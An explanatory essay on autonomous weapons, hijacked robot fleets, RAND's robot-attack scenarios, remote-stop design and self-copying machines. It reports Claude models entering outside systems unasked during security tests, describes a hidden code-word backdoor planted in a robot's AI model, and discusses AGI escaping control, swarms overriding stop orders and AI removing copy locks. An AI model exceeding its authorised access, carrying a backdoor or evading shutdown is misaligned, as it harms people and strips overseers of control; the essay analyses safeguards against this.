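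Finkelstein planned a proof of concept for April 2010 that did not require a moving vehicle. Biodiesel Magazine gave April 2011 as the date for a prototype vehicle and 2012 or 2013 for a working system. By 2015, Gizmodo's *Remember EATR, the Military Robot That Was Supposed to Eat Humans?* reported that the plans had been scrapped "as far as we know". The developer's page, Robotic Technology Inc.'s *Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot (EATR) Project*, still describes the project as advancing towards its next phase. Nobody appears to have demonstrated a vehicle that gathered its own fuel and drove on it.

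A finished EATR would have supplied its own energy, but it would still have needed a mechanic to replace parts when its saw went blunt or its engine wore out. Those visits would have been less frequent than the fuel deliveries it would otherwise have needed.

### Drones and spare parts made near the front

Field manufacture has advanced furthest in the war in Ukraine. Ukrainian officials say the country made more than 2 million drones in 2024 and about 4 million in 2025. Most are small quadcopters costing a few hundred dollars each, which pilots fly using video goggles. Hundreds of companies and volunteer groups assemble them from ready-made motors, cameras, circuit boards and batteries.

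Many brigades also run workshops behind the front. Technicians there fit explosives, replace burnt-out motors, strip wrecked drones for parts and change radio frequencies that the enemy has learned to jam. People can do this work by hand because a quadcopter has few parts and a soldier with a soldering iron can reach all of them.

Robots could save little labour by taking over drone assembly. If a person needs three hours to assemble a drone (an assumed figure), 4 million drones take 12 million hours, or a year's work for about 6,700 people. That is a small number in a country at war. Robot assemblers would also not relieve a shortage of motors or chips, most of which have come from China. In March 2025 the Ukrainian company Vyriy delivered 1,000 drones that it described as made entirely from Ukrainian components. This was progress, but those components presumably still contained foreign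 chips and magnets.

3D printers can make simpler parts. Ukrainian workshops print plastic mounts and casings, and in 2023 Ukraine received seven metal printers from the Australian company SPEE3D to make spare parts for armoured vehicles. That year, sailors on the American ship Bataan printed a replacement plate for an air compressor in five days. In each case a person had to find the fault, choose or draw the part, finish it and fit it.

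The American company Firestorm packs industrial printers into shipping containers so that troops can make drone airframes near the front. The crew still has to install motors and electronics shipped from ordinary factories, so the container shortens only the last stage of delivery.

The United States is trying to catch up with Ukraine's drone output. In November 2025 Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll said the Army was buying about 50,000 drones a year and wanted at least a million within two or three years.

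Ukraine also uses ground robots to carry ammunition and food forward and to bring wounded soldiers back. In December 2024 one of its brigades attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with ground robots and drones instead of infantry. Crews sometimes send one robot to tow another that is stuck. This is the closest current warfare comes to robots that maintain one another, but people steer both machines, and mechanics repair the damaged one after it returns.

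### What Replicator replicated

The Pentagon's Replicator programme was a plan to buy many cheap machines and, despite its name, did not involve machines that copy themselves. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced it in August 2023 as an answer to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. She wanted thousands of autonomous aircraft, boats and ground vehicles within two years. Responsible Statecraft's *Imagine killer AI robots in Gaza, in the Donbas* quotes her promise to "counter the PLA's mass with mass of our own", the PLA being China's armed forces.

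Companies build these drones in ordinary factories. Hicks hoped the Pentagon could reuse the fast purchasing process for other weapons. Making copies of the drones proved to be the hard part, even with people and factories to do it, and by the August 2025 deadline the programme had reportedly delivered hundreds rather than thousands.

### Why jamming favours onboard autonomy

A drone that needs its pilot becomes useless when the enemy jams the link. Designers can prevent this by letting the drone complete its attack without the pilot. Some Ukrainian drones already do this for the last few hundred metres. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the drone's software tracks the target and steers towards it even if the video cuts out. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, 2025) estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share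 of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army would then need one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten.

Long before the war in Ukraine, American commanders also wanted a person in control of a weapon that would still work if the enemy broke the connection. The Spider system, which the Pentagon developed as an alternative to older landmines, let one operator watch up to 84 munitions and decide whether to fire when somebody touched a tripwire. It also had a mode in which the victim set off the munition without an operator. Human Rights Watch quotes a 2001 report to Congress in which the US military chiefs called the system inadequate without this mode, partly because of "electronic countermeasures".

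The incentive to use autonomous weapons is probably strongest in the Pacific, where US forces expect unreliable communications in any war with China. War on the Rocks argues that this makes such weapons increasingly critical. DARPA's RACER programme has also finished its final tests of ground vehicles that drive themselves off-road without GPS or a stored route, as Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* reported in January 2026. In one demonstration, a RACER vehicle autonomously cleared a lane through a minefield with an explosive line charge, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA’s RACER Program Crosses Finish Line*.

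Armed forces can also counter jamming without autonomy. Since 2024 both Russia and Ukraine have flown large numbers of drones that trail a hair-thin optical fibre, often for 10 to 20 kilometres. A jammer can't affect the signal in the fibre, so the pilot keeps full control. The fibre adds weight and can snag, but its popularity shows that armies will accept these drawbacks to keep a person in charge.

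### Swarms, escalation and orders to stop

Drones that communicate with one another may also behave in ways nobody planned. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) mentions an American test in which planes released 103 small Perdix drones. The drones made decisions collectively and adapted their formation, including what the organisers called "self-healing". As in DARPA's minefield, the term means that the other members of the group rearranged themselves, not that one drone repaired another.

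Responsible Statecraft warns that such a swarm could settle on tactics that none of its programmers intended, such as attacking a communications centre that also serves nuclear forces. The enemy might take this for the start of a nuclear strike. In 2021, a US government commission on AI similarly warned that untested interactions between autonomous weapons could cause a conflict to escalate by accident, although its leaders favoured rapid military use of AI.

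Even simple machines can escalate a conflict by mistake. Suppose two countries' drones patrol the same strait, each with orders to return fire. One drone mistakes a sharp turn for an attack and shoots, the other side's drones shoot back, and dozens are fighting before an officer notices. Similar mistakes have already killed people even when humans supervised the weapons more closely. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft after mistaking them for incoming missiles, killing three airmen.

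Responsible Statecraft suggests that a swarm might override the instruction to return to base when it loses contact. It offers no case in which this has happened, and engineers could put the instruction in a separate timer that the swarm's software can't change. A more ordinary danger is that armies will remove the instruction themselves, because a drone that turns back whenever it loses contact never reaches a target where the enemy jams signals all day.

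A weapon that keeps operating after losing contact can't receive an order to stop. Landmines are the oldest example, since they go on killing after a ceasefire. With drones, the danger depends on how long they can keep operating. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones in the air and a ceasefire order reaches all but 50. If their batteries last half an hour, those 50 will stop attacking within half an hour. If they could refuel themselves, they would continue until they broke down or somebody destroyed them. Finkelstein's slides list the ability to occupy territory "with sensors or weapons indefinitely" as an advantage of EATR. Drones that could also repair themselves would not be stopped by breakdowns, and if they could copy themselves, destroying the original 50 might not end the attacks.

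### What holds armies back

Logistics are the main restraint now. A drone needs a charged battery, a warhead and usually somebody to launch it, so a drone force that lost its human support would stop fighting within hours or days. Ground robots and ships would last longer, but they also need fuel, ammunition and mechanics.

Commanders also have their own reasons to want control, since a weapon they can't switch off endangers their troops and blocks their advance. In its budget document, the Army praised Scorpion for slowing the enemy while "maintaining full friendly freedom of maneuver". Operators could ensure this by holding fire as their own vehicles passed. Maas and colleagues add that armies adopt new technology slowly, that private software firms' products often don't fit military requirements, and that well-publicised accidents can reduce enthusiasm.

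Maas and colleagues also doubted that anyone could soon obtain enough armed drones to kill a million people, citing a 2019 forecast that only 2,000 attack drones would be bought worldwide over ten years. The forecast concerned conventional military drones, but by 2024 Ukraine alone was making 2,000 drones of all kinds every nine hours. Supply is now a much weaker barrier than it looked in 2023, although having a large stock of small drones is still far from being able to kill a million people.

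The Spider case suggests that commanders want control for as long as they have a link, and a weapon that still works when they don't. Their wish for control will therefore probably do more to limit how long weapons operate alone than to prevent them from doing so.

### The rules in late 2026

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, sets US policy on autonomy in weapons, according to a March 2026 primer by the Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon distinguishes three levels of autonomy, as Just Security explains. A person chooses the targets for a semi-autonomous weapon. An operator-supervised weapon chooses its own targets while a person watches and can intervene. An autonomous weapon needs no further human input once activated.

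The Department of Defense directive bans none of these, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* takes this to mean that people must be able to intervene in a system and override it, while War on the Rocks emphasizes the judgment made before deploying the weapon. These readings differ most for a weapon out of radio contact, because nobody can override it. The directive does require a weapon that can't keep to its intended time and area to break off its attack or seek its operator's input, but a weapon whose radio link is jammed can only break off, and only if its software detects the problem.

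The 2012 version recognised that jamming and false signals could cause failures. Its definition of an "unintended engagement", quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), covers harm to people or objects that the operators did not mean to target. That version also barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from choosing new targets after losing contact.

The directive doesn't cover mines, unarmed vehicles or anything that isn't a weapon system. DARPA's hopping minefield would probably have been exempt, as would an unarmed robot that repaired weapons or built more robots. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

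International rules on autonomous weapons are further off. On 21 November a UN conference in Geneva failed to open treaty negotiations because its 128 member states decide by consensus and the United States and Russia objected. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary rules, while Russia argued that existing laws of war were enough. A group of government experts will instead draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding.

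The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* lists 98 states that support binding rules or are open to them, but under the consensus rule a few objectors can still block a treaty. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, so they would not cover self-repair or self-copying as such.

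The United States and China discussed the matter separately when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China, in its account, said AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Even if both countries keep to such an agreement, its wording could cover both an officer who approves every shot and one who launches a weapon and then loses contact with it for a week.

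## Could an attacker take over robots already in use?

An attacker could use robots that other people own, instead of having to buy or build them as armies do with drones. These robots would not need to repair or copy themselves, because factories have already built many of them and their owners charge and repair them until the attack. The attacker only needs many robots that connect to a network and share a security weakness.

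An attacker can exploit a shared weakness in many robots with little extra work. Breaking into 10,000 robots separately, at an hour each, would take more than a year of round-the-clock work. If they all obey the same server, breaking into that server once may be enough. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found weaknesses of this kind in several commercial robots, but the largest of these fleets consisted of vacuum cleaners and toys.

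### RAND's warning

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, considers what attackers could do with hijacked robots and artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The robots it covers include self-driving cars, drones, and household and business machines. It compares a hijacked robot to a disloyal employee because the robot is already inside the home or refinery, where people are used to it.

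They sort the possible harm by who attacks and how bad the result is.

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Stalking, extortion | Isolated assaults | A mass-casualty attack | None listed |
| Organised groups | Threats against rival groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty attacks |
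| Hostile states | Threats against leaders and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency | General warfare |

An AGI that had escaped human control could also be the attacker.

In their most detailed scenario, robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Other driverless vehicles block the highways, and driverless locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work nearby, and the ports handle a third of US container shipping capacity. Repairs could be slow if robots had already replaced many of the people who knew how to do them.

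Vermeer and colleagues warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving an adversary. The worst cases require robots that can move around, use their hands and run an AGI on board. They also worry that robots from Chinese suppliers could give China a way into American homes and workplaces.

A footnote excludes robots that an enemy state builds and sends to war. These require different defences, because air defences can shoot down an approaching drone but not a hijacked robot that is already inside a building. But the exclusion leaves out the most advanced danger of this kind. A state that can make millions of attack drones has less need to hijack robots, unless it wants to strike far from its borders or hide its involvement.

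### How many robots can one flaw expose?

The best evidence for RAND's claim comes from robot vacuums. In *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal tried to steer his new DJI vacuum with a game controller. He used an AI coding assistant to study how it communicated with DJI, and found that the company's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could watch through their cameras and listen through their microphones, but he reported the flaw instead of exploiting it.

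A flaw in Shark vacuums may have exposed far more machines. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) reports that a researcher found credentials from one vacuum could give access to others. In 24 hours he saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers in one region of the network, and about 674,000 devices responded to a probe. But *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reports that he took control of only one other vacuum, which he had also bought. The larger figures are therefore counts of machines that might have been exposed, and he may not have been able to control them all. The maker told Tom's Hardware that it had "completely addressed" the flaw (*Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*).

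Smaller fleets had similar problems. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) describes a test that started with one robot lawnmower and ended with the ability to send commands to 267. Azdoufal also gained access to what appeared to be the whole active fleet of 68,000 Eiliko toy robots, according to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026). He changed what one of them said to a reporter and told her an attacker could do the same to all of them at once.

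The closest match to RAND's wording is an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*. CISA warns that flaws in several Ecovacs vacuum models could let an attacker send them malicious updates. In 2024, Australia's public broadcaster ABC reported that attackers had taken over Ecovacs vacuums in homes in several American cities, shouted insults through their speakers and chased a dog with one.

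Humanoids have had serious flaws too. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes a weakness in two humanoids and two robot dogs from the Chinese company Unitree that gave an attacker within wireless range complete control. The researchers said an infected robot could infect others without human help. Unitree later said it had completed most of the fixes. Eleven months later, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported two new flaws that gave full control of a Unitree humanoid. The company has since released an update that reportedly blocks the attack, though the researcher who found the flaws has not checked it.

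That researcher also said the infection could pass from robot to robot, but he tested this on only two robots in one room (Modern Robotics & A.I.). Such an infection keeps spreading only if each infected robot comes within range of more than one vulnerable robot on average. It could spread through a warehouse full of identical humanoids, but it would usually die out among owners who have one robot each. A flaw in the maker's servers is more dangerous because an attacker could exploit it at any distance from the robots.

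RAND's concern about suppliers also has some support. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that Unitree's Go1 robot dogs came with an apparent backdoor that outsiders could use to spy on customers. Andreas Makris, who helped find both that problem and the 2025 weakness, told IEEE Spectrum he wondered whether Unitree created such flaws on purpose or through "sloppy development". The flaws alone don't show whether they were deliberate, but an attacker could use them in either case.

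Researchers tend to study robots that are cheap and easy to buy, so the published flaws don't show how secure the average robot is. The share of flaws that have been fixed is more informative. A database launched in December by a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference lists 255 flaws specific to robots, and only about half have a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of flaws in AI software. The group thinks 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety (Modern Robotics & A.I.).

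AI is also making flaws easier to find. In *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), the security firm IOActive describes tests in which an AI system received only a robot's name and access to it. With some human guidance, it found 38 flaws in a lawnmower, a window cleaner and a powered exoskeleton, 30 of them critical or high in severity. IOActive had found the same kinds of flaws in 2017. Makers can use the same tools to find flaws before attackers do, but the exoskeleton's maker replied that it was not accepting outside reports.

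AI systems have also broken into real computers without anyone asking them to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models entered outside systems during security tests, after being told they were in a simulation.

### What could hijacked robots do?

The robots that exist in large numbers can do little harm. Manufacturers made tens of millions of vacuum cleaners and drones in 2025, but only thousands of humanoids. Energy of motion gives a rough idea of how hard a robot could hit something:

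energy = ½ × mass × speed²

The masses and speeds below are typical values, chosen for illustration.

| Robot | Mass | Speed | Energy of motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner | 4 kg | 0.3 m/s | 0.2 joules |
| Walking humanoid | 60 kg | 1.5 m/s | 68 joules |
| Camera drone | 0.9 kg | 15 m/s | 101 joules |
| Car | 1,800 kg | 14 m/s | 176,000 joules |

A car moving at town speed has as much kinetic energy as about 1,700 camera drones. Kinetic energy understates the danger of a humanoid robot, whose hands could turn on a gas cooker or pick up a knife. A robot vacuum cleaner can trip someone on the stairs, but its camera and microphone are more useful to an attacker than its wheels. An attacker can't launch a drone that is stored with its battery removed.

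Cars are the most worrying robots at present. In 2015, the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep from miles away while a journalist was driving it on a highway, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The journalist could counter the attack to some extent, but an empty driverless car would have no one inside to intervene. Driverless cars are still far less common than ordinary ones, however.

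An attacker also needs a way to direct the robots after hijacking them. A robot vacuum's computer is far too weak to run a large AI model, so the attacker would have to run the model elsewhere. If 10,000 robots each sent 5 megabits of video per second, the attacker would have to handle 50 gigabits per second and pay for enough computing to steer them all. A humanoid with a powerful onboard computer would need much less outside bandwidth and computing, which is why RAND includes onboard computing among the dangerous abilities.

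Hijacked robots could be dangerous before robots are dependable enough for ordinary work. Current AI would control them clumsily. Even the best language model in Artificial Analysis' simulated tests failed about four times in ten. That is too unreliable for a factory, but an attack can do serious damage even if most of the robots fail. If only 5% of 10,000 hijacked humanoids started a fire, there would still be 500 fires.

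An attacker may not need AGI. DeGeurin (2026) reports in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* that computer scientists planted a hidden trigger in an AI model, so that a secret code word could make a robot dangerous. A malicious update like this could pass ordinary tests and do nothing unusual until the attacker sent the code word.

Given these limits, blocking the roads is a more plausible part of the port attack than blowing up the fuel tanks. Vehicles can block a road just by stopping in the wrong place. This happened without an attacker in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at dead traffic lights, holding up traffic. Blowing up fuel tanks requires explosives, which a software update can't supply. Someone would have to obtain and load them, or the robots would need access to a store of explosives and the dexterity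 to collect and load them.

RAND's claim is already partly right, because a single flaw can expose hundreds of thousands of robots. But the robots exposed so far could not carry out anything like the port attack. That could change within a few years if makers start producing humanoids by the million. If those humanoids came from a few makers and had today's security, one flaw could expose a very large number of capable machines.

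### Building robots that can do less

The most robust safeguard RAND proposes is to leave out abilities that a robot doesn't need. Vermeer and colleagues borrow this idea from computer security, where engineers call it "least functionality". For example, a robot that only inspects pipes doesn't need hands, and one that carries laundry doesn't need to run. An attacker who replaces a robot's software still can't add an arm, so this safeguard works even if all the others fail.

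But the limit has to be in the hardware. If a strong motor turns slowly only because the software restricts it, an attacker with full control can remove the restriction. A weaker motor or a fixed gear ratio can't be changed through software.

Least functionality makes robots less flexible. Companies are investing in humanoids because one design might do hundreds of jobs, and building a separate machine for each job would lose the savings of mass production. Some dangerous abilities also can't be removed without losing useful ones. For example, a robot strong enough to lift an elderly person out of bed could also injure that person. Least functionality therefore suits warehouses and hospitals with well-defined tasks better than homes, where owners want one robot to do many different tasks.

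### Closing the links

RAND also suggests that mobile robots receive wireless signals only from authorised sources. This would protect them from strangers nearby. It should be a minor restriction for robots that work from a stored map, but a much greater one for those that rely on a distant AI model or take instructions from several companies' systems.

The rule would also do little against the largest exposures found so far. Azdoufal reached the DJI vacuums through DJI's own servers, which the vacuums were supposed to trust. An authorised source can have a flaw or a dishonest employee, or be under orders from a government. To help in such cases, the rule would have to limit the commands that even an authorised source can give a robot, for instance by requiring a person in the room to approve certain actions.

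A stricter proposal would allow software updates only when a robot is at rest and wired to an authorised charging station. Vermeer and colleagues argue that this would prevent faulty updates from taking effect during a job and make it harder for outsiders to insert their own. It would also ensure regular updates, because every robot has to charge. A humanoid that charges several times a day would receive an urgent fix within hours.

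But the charging station usually gets the update from the internet, and if an attacker has corrupted the update at the maker, the robot will still receive it over the wire. The station can also be vulnerable, and CISA's warning about Ecovacs covered base stations as well as vacuums. Drones and farm robots that work far from their bases would also wait longer for fixes.

A cheaper first step would be a digital signature, which lets the robot check that an update comes from its maker. Two of the three products that IOActive tested lacked adequate protection against having their software replaced. A signature doesn't help if the attacker controls the maker's signing system. Makers could reduce that risk by sending each update to a few robots first, although this trial might not reveal a hidden trigger.

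### Keeping the power to stop a robot

Closing every link would also block the people trying to stop a hijacked robot. RAND wants robots to have receivers for signals to shut down or to keep away from places such as refineries, and wants authorised people to be able to take control through an encrypted link. An attacker could also use any of these to get in.

Armed forces use Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a robot dog. Spain's cybersecurity agency warned of flaws that could let outsiders steer it, trigger its emergency stop or lock out its operator, and no fix had been reported by early December (Modern Robotics & A.I.).

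Stopping a robot is also more complicated than cutting its power. A vacuum cleaner can halt where it is, but a drone would fall, and a robot holding a patient might drop them. Vermeer and colleagues therefore propose that a malfunctioning robot should prioritize avoiding people, then avoiding critical infrastructure, then moving to a safe place to wait for repair. A robot needs working sensors and trustworthy software to do this, and a hijacked robot may have neither.

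Officials noticed the same problem in an exercise. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which current and former officials and policy analysts played the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, an attack through vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learned that AI agents acting on their own were responsible.

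Players in every session wanted to shut down the affected machines, but rated the government's ability to do so as poor. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, and they would have needed help from many companies, some of them abroad. They also asked how a shutdown switch would work on a machine that an attacker already controlled, and some suggested building the switch into the hardware. In two sessions, players raised concerns about security and civil rights. Smith and colleagues at RAND recorded opinions about an invented crisis, so the exercises don't measure how well a real shutdown would work. But the players were right to ask about compromised machines, because an attacker with full control would probably disable any switch that depended on the main software.

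A separate stop circuit could reduce the conflict between closing robots' links to keep attackers out and being able to stop the robots remotely. It would have its own receiver and could do only one thing, such as cut power to a ground robot's motors or make a drone land. It would accept no data and have no connection through which an outsider could steer the robot. An attacker who broke into it could stop the robots but not use them as weapons.

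Stopping many robots at once can still do harm. If one signal could halt every driverless vehicle in a city, an attacker who obtained it could block the roads, which is half of the port attack RAND describes. Whoever controlled the signal would also have power over everyone who depended on the robots, as the restrictions on Ukraine's satellite service have shown. Separate codes for each maker and district would limit the damage from a stolen code, but would slow a nationwide shutdown. Remote stopping seems worth this risk for strong robots that can wait safely where they stop. It seems unnecessary for a robot vacuum cleaner, which its owner can pick up and switch off.

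### Banning dangerous combinations

As a last resort, Vermeer and colleagues at RAND would ban some combinations of robot abilities. They would ban the sale of armed, generally capable robots with AGI for any civilian use. They suggest robots that combine mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing to run an AGI might need to be banned in some sensitive places or carefully regulated elsewhere. They also consider banning fully automatic operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials.

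A ban on armed civilian robots would have little downside, since few legitimate jobs require one. An attacker could still fit a weapon to an ordinary robot, but the ban would keep ready-made armed robots out of reach. Keeping robots out of military command centres would also have little downside, because they would save little labour there.

Restricting the combination of mobility, dexterity and onboard AI would be far more expensive, because that combination would let robots replace human workers. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that almost any broad restriction has an economic cost. They also expect manufacturers to find designs that technically comply with a ban but defeat its purpose, and inspectors to struggle with the number of robots. A rule against AGI would be especially easy to dispute, since experts don't agree on what counts as AGI and general-purpose language models can already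 control robots.

Limiting a robot's onboard computing also makes it harder to keep its links closed. A robot without a powerful computer must either do simpler work or get its instructions from a distant AI, through a connection that an attacker might take over. RAND proposes giving robots narrower AI, trained for navigation and particular tasks. That would suit a delivery robot on a fixed route, but not a general household robot or a robot mechanic that has to diagnose unfamiliar faults.

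## Could self-copying machines escape human control?

Today's self-copying robots could not multiply against people's wishes, because people make their parts. In Science News Explores' *How to prevent the robot replication apocalypse*, Hod Lipson, whose laboratories built several of these robots, gives this as his reason for not worrying about runaway copying yet. That could change if somebody built microscopic machines that copied themselves from whatever material they found, or if an AI controlled enough robots to run its own mines, power stations and chip plants. The microscopic machines are very unlikely to arise by accident. An AI with its own industry is the more serious danger, and an AI might also take power while still relying on people for physical work.

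### Gray goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler described "assemblers", machines about the size of large molecules that would build things, including copies of themselves, by joining other molecules together. He warned that tough artificial "bacteria" of this kind could outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This scenario became known as gray goo.

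This concern reached a much wider public in April 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in Wired magazine. Joy pointed out that a bomb explodes only once, whereas one self-copying machine can become many. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work on robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology. Freitas and Merkle reply that a ban would fail and would mainly slow down the responsible groups who might otherwise develop defences.

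### What would limit runaway copying?

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000) calculates how fast such machines could consume all life on the Earth's surface. Drexler's designs are made largely of diamond-like carbon. Living things are about 23% carbon and contain usable energy, while rock is about 0.03% carbon and contains almost none. Gray goo would therefore consume plants and animals rather than rock. The ground would supply plenty of material for a metal robot, but no energy to power it.

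Freitas estimated that the simplest workable copier would have about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. If neither food nor heat limited copying, the descendants of one such machine could convert the biosphere into copies of themselves in about two hours. Wind would take about a month to carry them around the world from one place, but only six hours if somebody released them at 10,000 places. The designs need sulphur, which is scarce in living things, and this shortage could make copying up to 41 times slower.

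Waste heat is a tighter limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of copiers would release about 100 megajoules of heat. Living matter weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, so converting it would release about 5 × 10²³ joules. If the Earth's surface were 4 °C warmer, it would radiate roughly 10¹⁶ watts more into space. The shortest time in which the machines could finish without warming the planet further is therefore

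time = 5 × 10²³ joules ÷ 10¹⁶ watts = 5 × 10⁷ seconds

or about 19 months, which Freitas rounds to 20. Finishing in 12 days would heat the surface to the boiling point of water. Fast copiers would also reveal themselves early. At 100 seconds a copy, they would give off enough heat to warm the planet by nearly 20 °C when they had converted only 0.001% of living matter.

Machines that copied themselves more slowly would produce less heat, but they would have to consume living matter faster than it regrows. Freitas estimated the necessary rate at between 0.4% and 10% of the total a year. People would notice a loss of 10% a year even without measuring heat.

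The heat limit depends on how efficient the machines are. Drexler thought some chemical processes might in theory release a thousand times less heat, which would shorten the 12 days to about 17 minutes. Nobody has a design that efficient, and Freitas doubts early designs would do much better than living cells.

Peter McCluskey objected that the machines could kill living things without fully converting them, for example by turning 10% of the matter into copies and storing the rest in a "stomach". Destruction might then spread ten times faster, taking two months instead of 20. McCluskey is right that the calculation should use the energy needed to kill the biosphere, which is less than the energy needed to rebuild it as machines.

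Early detection would help only if people could also destroy the machines. Freitas expected defenders to have nanotechnology as advanced as the attackers', presumably including defensive machines released into the environment. Joy replied that such a defence would be too dangerous to use.

Freitas considered simpler copiers a greater risk in the near term. A machine that could digest only tyre rubber or road asphalt would not have to process thousands of kinds of living tissue. The world's roads contain about 30 billion tonnes of asphalt, and vehicles would carry the copiers from one road to the next.

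### Manufacturing without free-living copiers

Gray goo needs machines that can find food, digest it and reproduce outdoors. Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004) that a manufacturer has little reason to build them. Drexler summarised the argument in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), saying that machines that don't copy themselves would manufacture with molecules more simply and efficiently.

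Their alternative is a factory with tiny tools fixed in place, like the machines along an assembly line. People would supply it with purified chemicals and tell it what to make. It could make the parts for a second factory, just as a lathe can make parts for another lathe. The number of factories could therefore still grow exponentially, but no tool could leave and start copying itself outside.

This is a good reason to expect that nobody will create gray goo by accident. Freitas agreed that building self-copying machines able to consume the biosphere would take a long and deliberate effort, or reckless experiments with artificial life. But the argument doesn't cover people who want a weapon. It also applies less to space, where self-copying probes would be designed to use local materials without a supplier.

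Drexler later wrote that the gray goo scare came from a misreading of his book and made molecular manufacturing a taboo subject in the United States for a decade.

### Can copying machines evolve?

Von Neumann wanted his machines to pass on changes so that their descendants could improve. Safety engineers want to prevent this, because evolution could remove the limits designers build in. Suppose every robot stops after making ten copies, and a copying error deletes that rule in one of them. That robot and its descendants keep copying, so in time they outnumber all the others.

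Machines can evolve by natural selection only if they multiply, their offspring resemble them, and the offspring inherit differences between them. Freitas and Merkle therefore propose exact copying. If every robot has the same design, none has an inherited advantage, so natural selection cannot occur.

A checksum, a short number calculated from a whole file that changes if any part of the file changes, can make copying nearly exact. A new robot recalculates the number before it builds anything and stops if the result is wrong. If the design fills 10 gigabytes and copying gets one bit in a trillion wrong, about 8% of copies will contain an error. A 64-bit checksum misses a random error about once in 18 billion billion cases, so it would almost certainly catch every one of a billion faulty copies.

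An error could also disable the checking program. Encryption offers some protection. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, published guidelines around 2000 that recommend encrypting the design so that any copying error scrambles it, according to Freitas and Merkle, who helped write them. A robot that skipped the check would then have garbled instructions. Designed machines also tend to break when something changes at random, whereas living things have evolved to tolerate many mutations.

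Neither measure catches a fault in the hardware. Phoenix gives the example of a badly built robot arm that tends to build other arms with the same fault, even though the design file is perfect. Measuring each new arm against an independent standard would help, as long as the robots did not also copy the measuring tool with an error.

Learning is probably a bigger problem for modern robots. A robot that improves its own software, or receives improvements from other robots, changes without any copying error. Freitas and Merkle consider self-copying machines less safe when they can learn from more sources or exchange design information, and Merkle advised in 1989 against giving them anything like sexual reproduction. But robots that never learned would struggle with repair and mining, where conditions keep changing. Engineers could let robots learn new movements while locking the rules that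 govern copying, though an AI that could rewrite the whole system could also remove the lock.

### Machines that need a signal to copy

In a broadcast architecture, the copying machines don't hold the full instructions. A central computer stores the design and sends out one small step at a time, so copying stops if the signal stops. Merkle called the machines "gutless wonders" because they can barely follow an order such as moving an arm one nanometre to the left (Freitas and Merkle quote the description).

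Freitas and Merkle compare this arrangement to a living cell, whose DNA sends chemical messages to as many as ten million ribosomes, the small structures that make proteins. A ribosome can't make another cell by itself. The arrangement also makes each copier smaller, because the copier doesn't have to store the design, and lets the operator switch all the copiers to a new product at once.

A machine's default behavior when it receives no signal matters most in an emergency. In Philip K. Dick's story *Autofac*, people can't tell the automatic factories that the war is over, so the factories keep running and using up the planet's minerals. Machines that depend on broadcast instructions would stop copying themselves if someone jammed the transmitter or cut its power.

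The system could fail in several ways:

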